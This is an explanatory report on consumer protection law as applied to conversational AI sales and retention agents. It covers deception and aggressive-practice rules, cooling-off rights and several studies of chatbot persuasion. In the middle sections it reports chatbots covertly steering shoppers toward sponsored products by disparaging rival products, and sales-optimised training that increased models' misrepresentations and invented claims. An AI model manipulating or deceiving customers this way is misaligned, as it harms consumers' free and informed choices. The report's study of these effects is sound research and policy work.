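# Consumer Protection Against AI Agents That Sell and Retain Customers by Conversation

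## What does consumer law try to stop when a seller persuades?

Consumer protection law governs dealings between businesses and people who buy for private purposes. Much of it covers what a seller may say, how hard the seller may push, and when a buyer may back out. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human sellers in mind, but businesses now also use AI sales agents, which are language-model systems that sell to consumers or retain them as customers through conversation.

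Suppose a woman opens her broadband company's chat window because her video calls keep freezing. The AI sales agent checks her line, asks how many people share the connection, and recommends a faster plan for $15 more a month. She came for a repair, but four minutes after her first message she has agreed to a new twelve-month contract. She does not know that the company instructed the agent to suggest the faster plan to anyone who complains about speed.

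A man types that he wants to cancel his travel membership. The agent asks why, reminds him of an airport lounge he has never visited, and offers him three months at half price, a deal it calls "specially selected" for him. He declines, and the agent proposes a pause instead. After a few more exchanges, he gives up and stays. The half-price deal is a save offer, which is a discount or argument that a business puts to a customer who has asked to cancel.

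Both conversations are fictional, but companies sell software for these jobs. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, offers telecoms and media firms an agent that recommends products and treats a cancellation request as an opportunity for "upsell or churn prevention". Sierra's *Lasting relationships*, a post aimed at business clients, reports that a travel platform's agent raised "plan keeps" by 5%, and that an insurer's agent spots customers who are leaning towards cancelling and makes them personal offers before they decide. The post is good evidence of what clients pay for, but it gives no sample size or comparison group, so the 5% is weak evidence of what such agents achieve.

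### Why the law lets sellers persuade

Nothing in either conversation is plainly unlawful. The broadband customer may need the faster plan, and the half-price deal may be a good one. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) traces the law back to fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. Sellers had to deal honestly, but buyers had to look after their own interests. On this view, a seller can argue well without doing wrong, as long as they don't take the decision away from the buyer by deception or coercion.

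Modern statutes draw the same line. The preamble to the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) exempts product placement, brand differentiation and incentives that influence buyers without impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, took a similar position in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, writing that it brings cases "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions" but to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to free choice. A regulator seldom knows whether a given person should buy a broadband plan but can more easily find out whether someone lied about it.

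Terryn and Martos Marquez write in *AI and Consumer Protection* that EU consumer law came to centre on a rational consumer with a right to choose according to their own preferences. The law therefore protects consumers mainly through information. Controlling the content of contracts comes second, because it intrudes further on the parties' freedom.

### Deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and leaves the FTC and the courts to decide what those words cover. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) said it considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not show that anyone was misled.

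The legal test is the overall impression a seller gives. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, and a seller who uses a trick to get a first meeting may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before signing. The law tolerates some misunderstanding, so a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in the United States although a few customers might think it came from Denmark. Obvious exaggeration is also lawful, as is an opinion the speaker honestly holds, if the buyer understands where it comes from. The FTC (2016) restated the test in a statement on advertisements that look like ordinary editorial content.

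EU law achieves much the same result by prohibiting "misleading" practices. Under the European Union's directive, a practice is misleading if it leads consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, either because it contains false information or because its overall presentation deceives the average consumer, even if every fact is correct. A trader (the business that stands to make the sale, whether a person or a machine talks to the customer) can also mislead by leaving out information the buyer needs or by hiding the commercial purpose of a message.

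If the agent told the broadband customer that her old plan could not carry video calls, and it could, that would be deception in both the US and Europe. It is harder to judge the agent's silence about the company's instruction, or its use of the phrase "specially selected". Tsoury (2026), in *The rules behind the retention offer*, describes an enforcement policy that the FTC proposed on 19 August 2026. Under the proposal, a business that sets a price using personal data should clearly disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data, where consumers reasonably expect the price not to vary with their data. In the FTC's view, telling the customer only that the price was "specially selected" would probably mislead.

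### Unfairness, aggressive practice and undue influence

US law separately prohibits unfair practices, even when the seller says nothing false. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC set out this test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into section 5 of the FTC Act in 1994. The injury is usually financial, and offended feelings ordinarily do not count as substantial injury. A small loss can count if it is spread over many people.

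Whether persuasion is unfair depends mostly on whether the buyer could have avoided the harm, and a buyer can normally avoid a bad deal by saying no. The cases the FTC cited in 1980 show how far sellers had gone before the agency called their pressure unfair. Servicemen from the Holland Furnace Company took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owner agreed to buy parts or services. At Arthur Murray dance studios, teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until the customer signed a contract. Pressure in a chat window is much easier to escape, because the customer can close the window at any moment.

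"Unfair" has a wider meaning in Europe. Under the European Union's directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and honesty one may expect of a professional and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behavior. Misleading and aggressive practices both count as unfair, and an annex lists specific tactics that are always unlawful.

A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts and authorities consider the timing and persistence of the approach, any threats or abuse, whether the trader knowingly exploited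 a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement, and any "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract. Max-EuP 2012's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, an encyclopaedia entry on European private law, distinguishes these rules, which protect the consumer's freedom to choose, from rules against misleading practices, which protect the basis of the choice.

Under Section 5, the FTC treats undue influence as one way a practice can be unfair, not as a separate violation. Its example is the sale of fraudulent "cures" to seriously ill cancer patients. In 1980 the FTC conceded that undue influence is hard to define in advertising, and said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that do significant harm.

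The travel customer's chat falls within the EU rules because they apply before, during and after a sale, and cover decisions to keep a product as well as to buy one. A single offer to keep him as a customer would hardly be aggressive, but ten in a row might be. So might a single offer that used the agent's record that he had just lost his job and was afraid of losing his last small luxury.

Both legal systems judge a practice by its effect on a reasonable or average person, or on an average member of the group a seller targets. Terryn and Martos Marquez relay the criticism that this test ignores ordinary biases in judgement, and they argue that most people are vulnerable when the seller holds detailed data about them. Dickinson worries that the law can also prohibit too much. In his reading, the ban on manipulative interfaces in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, covers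 truthful offers that are simply very persuasive. Both arguments concern a true, courteous, well-timed pitch that works. The general prohibitions mostly don't prohibit such a pitch, and they are also hard to apply to what a language model writes. Dickinson's objection has less force against rules that leave every offer lawful and give the buyer time, facts or a way out.

### Who enforces the rules

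In the United States the FTC enforces section 5 against most businesses, though not against banks or airlines. In the European Union national authorities and courts enforce the directive, and each member state sets its own penalties. In the United Kingdom the main enforcer is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can fine businesses up to 10% of annual global turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the sale of financial products. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces Australia's national consumer law alongside state and territory agencies.

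Enforcers target the trader, whether a person or an AI agent spoke to the customer. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) lists product recommendations among the uses businesses may be exploring, and the CMA tells businesses that if an agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible".

The penalties a company faces depend on which rule it breaks. Under section 5, the FTC's usual first response to a deceptive or unfair practice is an order to stop. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company violates a final order, knowingly repeats a practice that the FTC has already condemned in a contested case, or knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule. The U.S. Code sets the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts upwards for inflation. A company can therefore face a civil penalty for a first offence if it knowingly breaks a specific rule, but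 ordinarily not if it violates only section 5's general ban.

### Five points at which a rule can act

Besides the general prohibitions, legislatures and regulators have added specific measures that each apply at a particular point in a trader's dealings with a customer.

| Point | Tools | What has to happen for the tool to help |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Limits on unsolicited approaches, meaning sales contacts the consumer did not ask for, such as do-not-call lists | Sellers stay away; under some schemes the consumer must first register |
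| During the pitch | Disclosure mandates (legal duties to tell the consumer a stated fact); bans on deception and aggressive practice; cases against dark patterns | The consumer notices the fact and uses it, or an enforcer acts against the seller |
| Between pitch and contract | Deferred sale: no completed sale until a set time after the pitch. Opt-in confirmation: the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it after a delay | Under a deferred sale, time passes; under opt-in confirmation, a buyer with doubts can do nothing |
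| After the contract | Cooling-off period: a set time in which the buyer may cancel without giving a reason | The buyer knows of the right and cancels in time |
| At exit | Rules on cancellation flows, the steps a customer must complete to end a subscription, and on save offers | The customer asks to leave, and the business complies |

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Sellers use them both when customers buy and when they try to cancel. The rules on cancelling matter most for auto-renewing subscriptions, which keep charging until the customer cancels and which US law calls negative options. A related rule takes effect in California on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses there will have to try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to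 a person within 15 minutes, or else call back.

Opt-in confirmation and a cooling-off period both give the buyer time to reconsider, but only opt-in confirmation ends the contract if the buyer does nothing. For customers who are busy, embarrassed or unaware of their rights, this difference could matter more than the length of the delay.

### Remedy and deterrence

A cooling-off period, which lawmakers first devised for doorstep sales, lets a buyer who regrets a purchase cancel it and get the money back. It can also deter pressure selling, because a salesman who expects pressured customers to cancel has less reason to pressure them. When it does, even buyers who have never heard of the right benefit from it.

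The FTC relied on deterrence to justify its 1975 Holder Rule, which lets people who bought defective goods on credit raise their complaint against the lender as well as the seller. The agency expected lenders to police the sellers they financed, so that bad sellers would improve or lose their funding. On that reasoning, the rule could succeed even if few buyers invoked it. Dickinson goes further and attributes most of the prevention of deception to sellers' concern for their reputation and the background threat of lawsuits, but he offers this as a general account, without measurements.

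A low cancellation rate is hard to interpret because a cooling-off rule can also deter sellers from pressuring buyers. Suppose buyers cancel 20 of 1,000 doorstep contracts. That 2% rate is the share of buyers who regret the purchase multiplied by the share of those who then cancel. Perhaps 400 buyers regretted the purchase and only one in twenty of them cancelled, in which case the rule failed 380 people. Or perhaps sellers had stopped using the hard pitch, so only 25 buyers regretted the purchase and 20 of them cancelled.

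The deterrence explanation requires a credible threat. Sellers will soften their tactics only if they believe that pressured buyers would cancel in large numbers or that an enforcer would punish the seller. If buyers don't know their rights, sellers will soon notice, and a low cancellation rate then means that the rule is protecting few buyers. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, such as surveys of regret or a comparison of sales tactics before and after the rule. The timing of cancellations may also help. Cancellations that start high and fall as sellers adapt would fit deterrence, while a rate that is negligible from the first month looks more like ignorance or inertia, unless sellers changed their tactics before the rule took effect.

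## How much can a conversational AI agent change what people buy?

The broadband customer's chat could have raised the company's sales in three ways. The agent may have steered her from a cheaper plan that would have met her needs to a more expensive one. It may have raised her total spending by $15 a month that she would otherwise have saved. Or it may have helped her find what she wanted, a connection that doesn't freeze. One conversation can do all three, and the sale looks the same in the company's accounts. The mix matters for consumer law because a rule that hampers steering may be worth its drawbacks, while one that hampers good advice leaves customers worse off.

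### Steering readers to sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) isolates the effect of steering shoppers toward sponsored products. It reports two experiments, with predictions registered in advance, on 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. Behind the scenes, software randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Because the selection was random, sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and a shopper under no influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

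One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that looked up books matching their request and showed five at a time, one of them sponsored. The first and mildest version of the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. In the second, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The third used the same persuasion but added a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand. In the fourth, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

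| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
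| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap could be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people had a much larger effect. Assuming persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it won over nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else. Each chat ran on one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

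People who saw the label and warning chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. Most of them still chose a sponsored book, though the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Concealment reduced the chatbot's effect by more than half, apparently because a model that has to look impartial must hold back.

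A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero, and these zeros account for most of the low scores. When the chatbot persuaded without a label, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did correctly identified the promoted product 80.1% of the time.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbots had changed which book people chose without making them more likely to keep it, although the researchers had predicted both effects. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 13% of those who had first kept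 it.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced people, since most stood by their choice even then. A simpler explanation is that all five books on display matched the reader's request, so the sponsored one was usually fine. Broadband plans differ more than those books did, and a customer steered to the wrong plan keeps paying for it every month.

### How the models steered

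The researchers sorted the chatbots' behavior into eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that criticize its rivals. Three other language models labelled all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion groups, and the researchers counted a strategy only when all three models agreed.

The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing the others. For sponsored books, they were also more likely to link the book to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points), make plausible claims of acclaim that the catalogue couldn't confirm (43 points) and cite the book's popularity (33 points). Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were rare, with a difference of 3 points. In the labelled version, the chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

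The chatbots were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats and warnings to unsponsored books than to sponsored ones, and 42 points more likely to give unsponsored books flat descriptions that read like genre labels. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Disparaging unsponsored books seems to have mattered more than praise. Chats in which the model hedged only about unsponsored books were 20.9 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than chats in which it hedged evenly. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for personal appeals. These are associations, because the models chose their own tactics and easily persuaded readers may have prompted them to use these tactics more. Praise showed no such association, but nearly every chat contained it, so there was little variation to analyze.

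Little of this is deception in the ordinary sense. A dull sentence about a good book contains no false statement, so an enforcer would have to argue that the overall impression misled the reader. The chatbot that reads most like an honest adviser may also be the hardest to catch, since hiding the persuasion mostly meant describing rival products more fully and making fewer personal appeals.

### Low stakes and an explicit instruction

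Most participants gave up their book for $1, although the average title in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot, nearly everybody took the cash when offered $2. So the 61.2% comes from a choice that most people cared very little about, made with someone else's money in a session of about eleven minutes. People with little at stake may be happy to let a chatbot decide. People choosing a two-year contract would presumably resist more, and they could look up the alternatives, which the study's rules forbade.

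Other features of the design suggest the effect could be larger in practice. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, while a real trader could match the promoted product to the customer. A real agent might also talk to the same person for months and gain or lose their trust. The study covered only one type of product and one session, so it can't show whether the effect would grow or shrink.

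The models also followed the researchers' instructions. Companies might hesitate to write "persuade the user to pick the sponsored item" into an agent's instructions, but a much gentler instruction can also lead a model to recommend that item. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which, after a soft nudge from the operator, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. In the paper's own tests, a short request typed by the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models. Those tests recorded the models' recommendations and involved no buyers. The remedy also depends on the user suspecting something, and most people in the book experiment did not.

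### Sales in a real online shop

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied people spending their own money. Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large cross-border shopping platform tested seven uses of generative AI by randomly assigning customers (in one case, products) to the new system or the old one.

The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. Of 44,614 customers who asked for help, two thirds got the chatbot and the rest got an automatic message that no help was available. The chatbot group spent 16.3% more per person. The share who bought anything was 21.7% higher in that group, at about 7.3% compared with about 6.0%, while the average basket didn't differ significantly.

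The automatic message is a weak comparison because customers who ask a question and get turned away may leave in annoyance. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as the platform's human staff. Customers who got the chatbot with a person on hand for hard cases spent 11.5% more than those who dealt only with people, though that result is statistically weak. Much of the 16.3% therefore seems to come from having a competent seller in the chat, whether human or AI.

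Fang and colleagues had no access to the transcripts, so they could not separate the effect of informing customers from the effect of persuading them. In their other experiments, better translation of search queries raised sales by 2.9%, and fuller product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. AI-written push notifications and advertisement titles, which come closest to pure promotion, produced no significant gain. The systems may have mostly helped people find things, or the promotional copy may have been poor, since the platform had not tuned its model for writing advertisements. Newer and less active customers responded most to the AI tools. They have the most to learn about the site, but they may also be easier to persuade.

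Returns did not rise significantly in the chatbot group over the following year, and the share of good reviews rose slightly. Two of the researchers had consulted for the platform, and a third was its employee. The models date from 2023, so the results are better evidence of the value of answering customers than of how persuasive a current model could be.

### The Javo trial

The maker of a commercial AI sales agent called Javo has published a larger and more recent trial. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) covers 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026 to 100 websites selling furniture, hotel rooms, language courses and other products. Software randomly assigned each visitor to a version of the site with no agent, with Javo, or with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. On 20 of the sites, some visitors instead got the usual human chat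 staff. Both AI agents introduced themselves as AI, although Luo and colleagues (2019) had found that telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot sharply reduced purchases.

Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a margin of error from 5.1% to 14.9%. That average includes the 92% of visitors who never typed a message. The share of visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead rose by 8.0%, which suggests most of the extra revenue came from additional customers rather than bigger orders. Among visitors who chatted, 21.6% more became customers or leads with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent.

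Javo turned 11.26% of chats into a sale or lead, about the same as human staff (11.20%). But a conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for one with a person. That low cost nearly removes the limit that wages have always placed on how many customers a company can afford to pitch to individually.

The trial's figures showed no sign of customer regret. Customers returned 4.0% of orders in the Javo group, against 4.1% with no agent, and cancelled 11.9% of bookings, against 12.2%. Complaints came to 0.18 per thousand visitors, against 0.20. These numbers make crude pressure selling unlikely, because people who are bullied into buying something tend to complain. They are weaker evidence against quiet steering. In the book experiment, the steered readers were as content as everyone else until somebody told them what had happened, and return rates can't measure regret that buyers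 would feel only if they learned they had been steered.

The sales figures warrant caution. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that runs Javo, and he does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. Many of the websites came through his network of clients. The plan was to subtract refunds up to 30 October, but the paper appeared that same month, so some late refunds may be missing. The threshold for the comparison with human staff is 10% in the paper's plan but 7% in its results, though Javo passes both.

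The reported figures, if correct, also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less per visitor than no agent. Javo reportedly earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent (1.100 divided by 1.169 is 0.94). A clumsy agent could drive buyers away, but this result would be surprising given the results of Fang and colleagues.

The 16.9% overall increase is hard to explain. Only 8% of visitors chatted, and the two agents looked identical until the first reply, so the whole difference must come from those people. If Javo's advantage among them was 21.6%, they would have to account for 78% of all revenue to produce a 16.9% increase overall, but at the purchase rates assumed in the trial's own plan, they would account for only about 29% of purchases. Javo could still have reached 16.9% by persuading chatters to place much larger orders, but the published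 results don't include order values for that group. Javo probably raised sales, but the size of the increase is rather uncertain.

### What the studies measured

| Study | Steering between products | Total spending | Helping people find what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Measured directly, with random sponsorship | Only the choice between a book and $1, which did not differ between groups | Readers' own ratings of fit, no better with chat than with search |
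| Fang and colleagues | No data | Spending on one platform | Indirect signs from returns and reviews |
| Tannenbaum | No data | Revenue on each website | Indirect signs from returns, cancellations and complaints |

Neither field study measured households' total spending. A visitor who buys a lamp after a chat might otherwise have bought one from another shop, in which case the agent moved the sale without changing how much the customer spent. Researchers would need bank or card records across sellers to tell whether total spending changed.

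A trader's own chat logs would not answer these questions either. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a recommendation in a transcript is not evidence that a purchase followed. Measuring persuasion requires a comparison with people who did not get the sales pitch.

None of the three studies tested save offers or other attempts to keep customers who are leaving, although other researchers have studied AI companions that try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. For ordinary subscriptions, the 5% that Sierra reports for a travel client is still a marketing figure.

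### How an agent learns to persuade without instructions

The simplest way to make an AI sales agent is to tell a general-purpose model to sell. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, tried this with a small OpenAI model and five invented shopping scenarios. With the instruction, all five replies proposed a concrete next step such as a trial or a booking, compared with two without it. The model made a clear and correct choice of product in only three cases, with or without the instruction. It also recommended a 24-month office contract to a buyer who had said they might outgrow the space in six months. Five cases are too few to prove a general pattern, but they illustrate that telling a model to close the sale doesn't improve its advice.

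Training changes the model itself. According to Tannenbaum, the company built Javo from Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download and modify, as follows:

1. It gathered 4.6 million conversations in which people meant to buy, book or choose a provider, and linked about a sixth of them to a recorded outcome.
2. It trained the model to imitate sellers. The model saw a conversation up to some point and learned to write what the seller had written next, over 1.65 million examples.
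3. It assembled 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one reply came before progress, such as a booking or a stated wish to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Training made replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely.
4. It added 34,000 examples that taught limits. The agent should offer no unauthorised discount, claim nothing that the catalogue doesn't support, admit to being an AI when asked, and pass the customer to a person on request.

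In the third step, an agent can learn to manipulate customers even if nobody at the company intends it and no document contains an instruction to do it. Suppose that in many chats about slow broadband, some sellers wrote that the basic plan is enough for two people, and the customers thanked them and left. Other sellers wrote that households often find the basic plan frustrating, and more of those customers upgraded. Training favours the second reply. The data record that a sale followed but not why, so the model gets the same reward whether the reply informed the customer or worried them.

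Two groups have tested whether rewarding results in this way makes models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for electronics, let simulated customers choose between pairs of pitches, and trained the models on the winners. They told the models to stay truthful. With the more elaborate of two training methods, a model from Meta's Llama family won 55.9% of contests against its original version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family sold barely better after training, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.27%.

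These changes are small. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods, so the trade-off was less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's text in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) found a much larger effect when the reward depended almost entirely on changing a listener's mind. Its models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court and earned points for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims in a task they weren't trained on, where they tried to get a buyer to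 view a house.

Honest methods such as logical argument also moved the jurors, but the training rewarded honest and dishonest methods alike. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as false, so some of the fabrication was closer to confusion than to lying. Wei and colleagues got the best results when they combined guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones.

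Both experiments used small models and simulated audiences, which never return products. A company with real customers has some reason to discourage lies, and Javo's fourth training step appears to have done so. Auditors who sampled the trial's conversations found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. The step also seems to have had little effect on how well Javo sells. In tests with simulated customers, Javo scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling without the step and 7.01 with it, a difference within the margin of error.

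Javo's auditors checked for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers, false urgency, invented reviews, pressure after a refusal, and failures to disclose the AI or hand over to a person. But none of these categories covers the two tactics that Salvi and colleagues linked most strongly to the reader's choice, which were caveats about the rival products and dull descriptions of them. An agent could learn both tactics from its sales records and still pass the audit.

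### Advertising and checkout in chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August, they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 by October. In the same month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads reached 89 countries and that ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users.

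These advertisements work differently from the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment. A language model infers the user's intent from several messages, and the system runs an ad auction (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). That system is separate from the one that writes the answers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The closest match in the experiment is the chatbot that listed the sponsored book first and described it neutrally, and its effect was too small to distinguish from that of a search page. Some advertising agencies have complained that ChatGPT ads perform poorly (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026), which is weak evidence but consistent with that result.

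Companies have also brought the purchase closer to the conversation. Salvi and colleagues list OpenAI's 2025 launch of Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Google's shopping tools for retailers in early 2026, and shopping assistants from Amazon, eBay and Walmart. Javo can put a product in the customer's basket or start a booking without leaving the chat. A shorter step from recommendation to order gives the customer less chance to compare prices or reconsider.

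Separating advertising from answers protects users of a general assistant as long as the company maintains the separation. A trader's own website has no equivalent protection, where the same business chooses the agent, writes its instructions and profits from every answer that leads to a sale.

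## Did the right to cancel a doorstep sale protect buyers?

Britain's Hire Purchase Act 1964 let some buyers cancel agreements to pay for goods in instalments, and American lawmakers copied the idea. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces it to the Molony committee, which in its 1962 report on consumer protection called a right to cancel a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive". The committee suggested it anyway because it thought the buyers who needed protection were "usually ignorant and credulous" and the sellers unscrupulous. It also worried that a salesman willing to deceive the customer would deceive the finance company about what had happened and when.

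Michigan passed a cooling-off law in 1965, and other states soon followed. In 1968 Congress gave borrowers three days to cancel many loans secured on their homes. The House had voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before signing. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel after signing and gave no reason in their report. Congress also considered a cooling-off law for doorstep sales but never passed one. The FTC held hearings in 1971 and adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in October 1972. The rule took effect in 1974.

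### What lawmakers wanted to stop

Many doorstep sellers worked from scripts. Maryland's attorney general gave Congress one for selling cameras, in which the salesman quoted a price of $9.97 a year. Near the end of the visit, he was to say that other customers disliked dragging out such small payments, and ask whether the family could send $9.97 a month instead. The family would then pay the same total, about $150, in 15 months instead of 15 years, and save the company "about 14 years of bookkeeping expense".

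A script for selling encyclopedias began, "I'm not a salesman so please don't be alarmed". The salesman then offered the family a $489 set for free in return for a letter of praise. They only had to pay for yearbooks and a research service that kept the set up to date, at 9 cents a day for ten years, or about $330. He then suggested that they pay it off in two years instead of ten.

Supporters of a cooling-off period made three main arguments. One was that people found sellers' pressure hard to resist. Dianne McKaig of the Michigan Consumer Council told the FTC that high-pressure salesmen were "trading on the inherent good manners of people". Another witness, Christian White, had turned down a magazine salesman twice, and each time the man started his pitch again from the beginning. White finally agreed in order to get him out of the house. When he later tried to visit the company to cancel,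 he found its address was fake.

Supporters also argued that a buyer at home could not walk away from a seller as a shopper can leave a store. A homeowner who goes out of the back door will find that "the salesman is still in his living room", as the law student Richard Levin put it. Finally, supporters argued that a few days' grace would let the buyer check prices. Before the internet, someone buying at home had no quick way to find out what other sellers charged, and the FTC concluded that excessive prices were common.

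All three arguments depend on the salesman leaving. The buyer can then calm down, talk to a spouse or call a shop without the salesman arguing back.

### How the three-day right works

The current text of the regulation, eCFR's *The Rule*, makes it an unfair and deceptive practice for a doorstep seller to skip any of the seller's duties below:

1. When the buyer signs, the seller hands over a copy of the contract or a receipt in the language of the sales pitch. It states in bold type that the buyer may cancel until midnight of the third business day after the sale.
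2. The seller supplies two copies of a cancellation form, with the seller's address and the deadline already filled in, and tells the buyer about the right aloud.
3. To cancel, the buyer mails or delivers a signed and dated notice by the deadline, without having to give a reason. The official form still lists the telegram as an option.
4. Within ten business days of receiving the notice, the seller refunds all payments and returns anything the buyer traded in. The buyer makes the goods available for collection and may keep them if the seller doesn't pick them up within 20 days.

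The seller may not put a waiver of these rights in the contract. The seller also may not pass the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight of the fifth business day, so the buyer has time to cancel before a lender becomes involved.

The FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* applies when a seller "personally solicits" a sale, even at the buyer's invitation, and the buyer agrees somewhere other than the seller's place of business. It excludes emergencies, home sales under $25, sales under $130 at temporary locations such as rented halls, and deals negotiated at the seller's permanent premises. *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule*, a 1975 article, gives the example of a customer who discusses carpets in a shop and then asks for a salesman to come and measure. That customer cannot cancel under the rule, but one who had discussed the carpets only by telephone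 could.

The FTC tells consumers that the rule does not cover sales made entirely online, by mail or by telephone. So the broadband customer who agreed to a faster plan in a chat window would have no right to cancel under it.

### How often buyers cancelled

Connecticut's early law gave buyers only one day to cancel. Sovern describes a 1969 study in the *Yale Law Journal* in which seven dealers said that customers had used the right, and two of those had seen it happen more than three times. About 90% of the dealers who responded said they had let customers cancel even before the law. The study concluded that one day was too short, because most buyers reconsider only after the goods arrive, and that three days would probably make little difference.

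Sovern also reports two surveys of the rule that the FTC sponsored in 1981. The Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers and found nobody who had used the rule to cancel. But many of them had bought nothing that the rule covered, which weakens this as evidence that the rule failed. In the previous year, 16.4% had bought from a door-to-door seller, 12.4% from a salesperson at work, and 31.4% at a "product party". The researchers counted only 28 dissatisfied buyers, and only seven people had been unhappy before the goods arrived. Ignorance of the right does not seem to have been the main problem, because 80.2% of buyers said they had learned of it before agreeing to buy.

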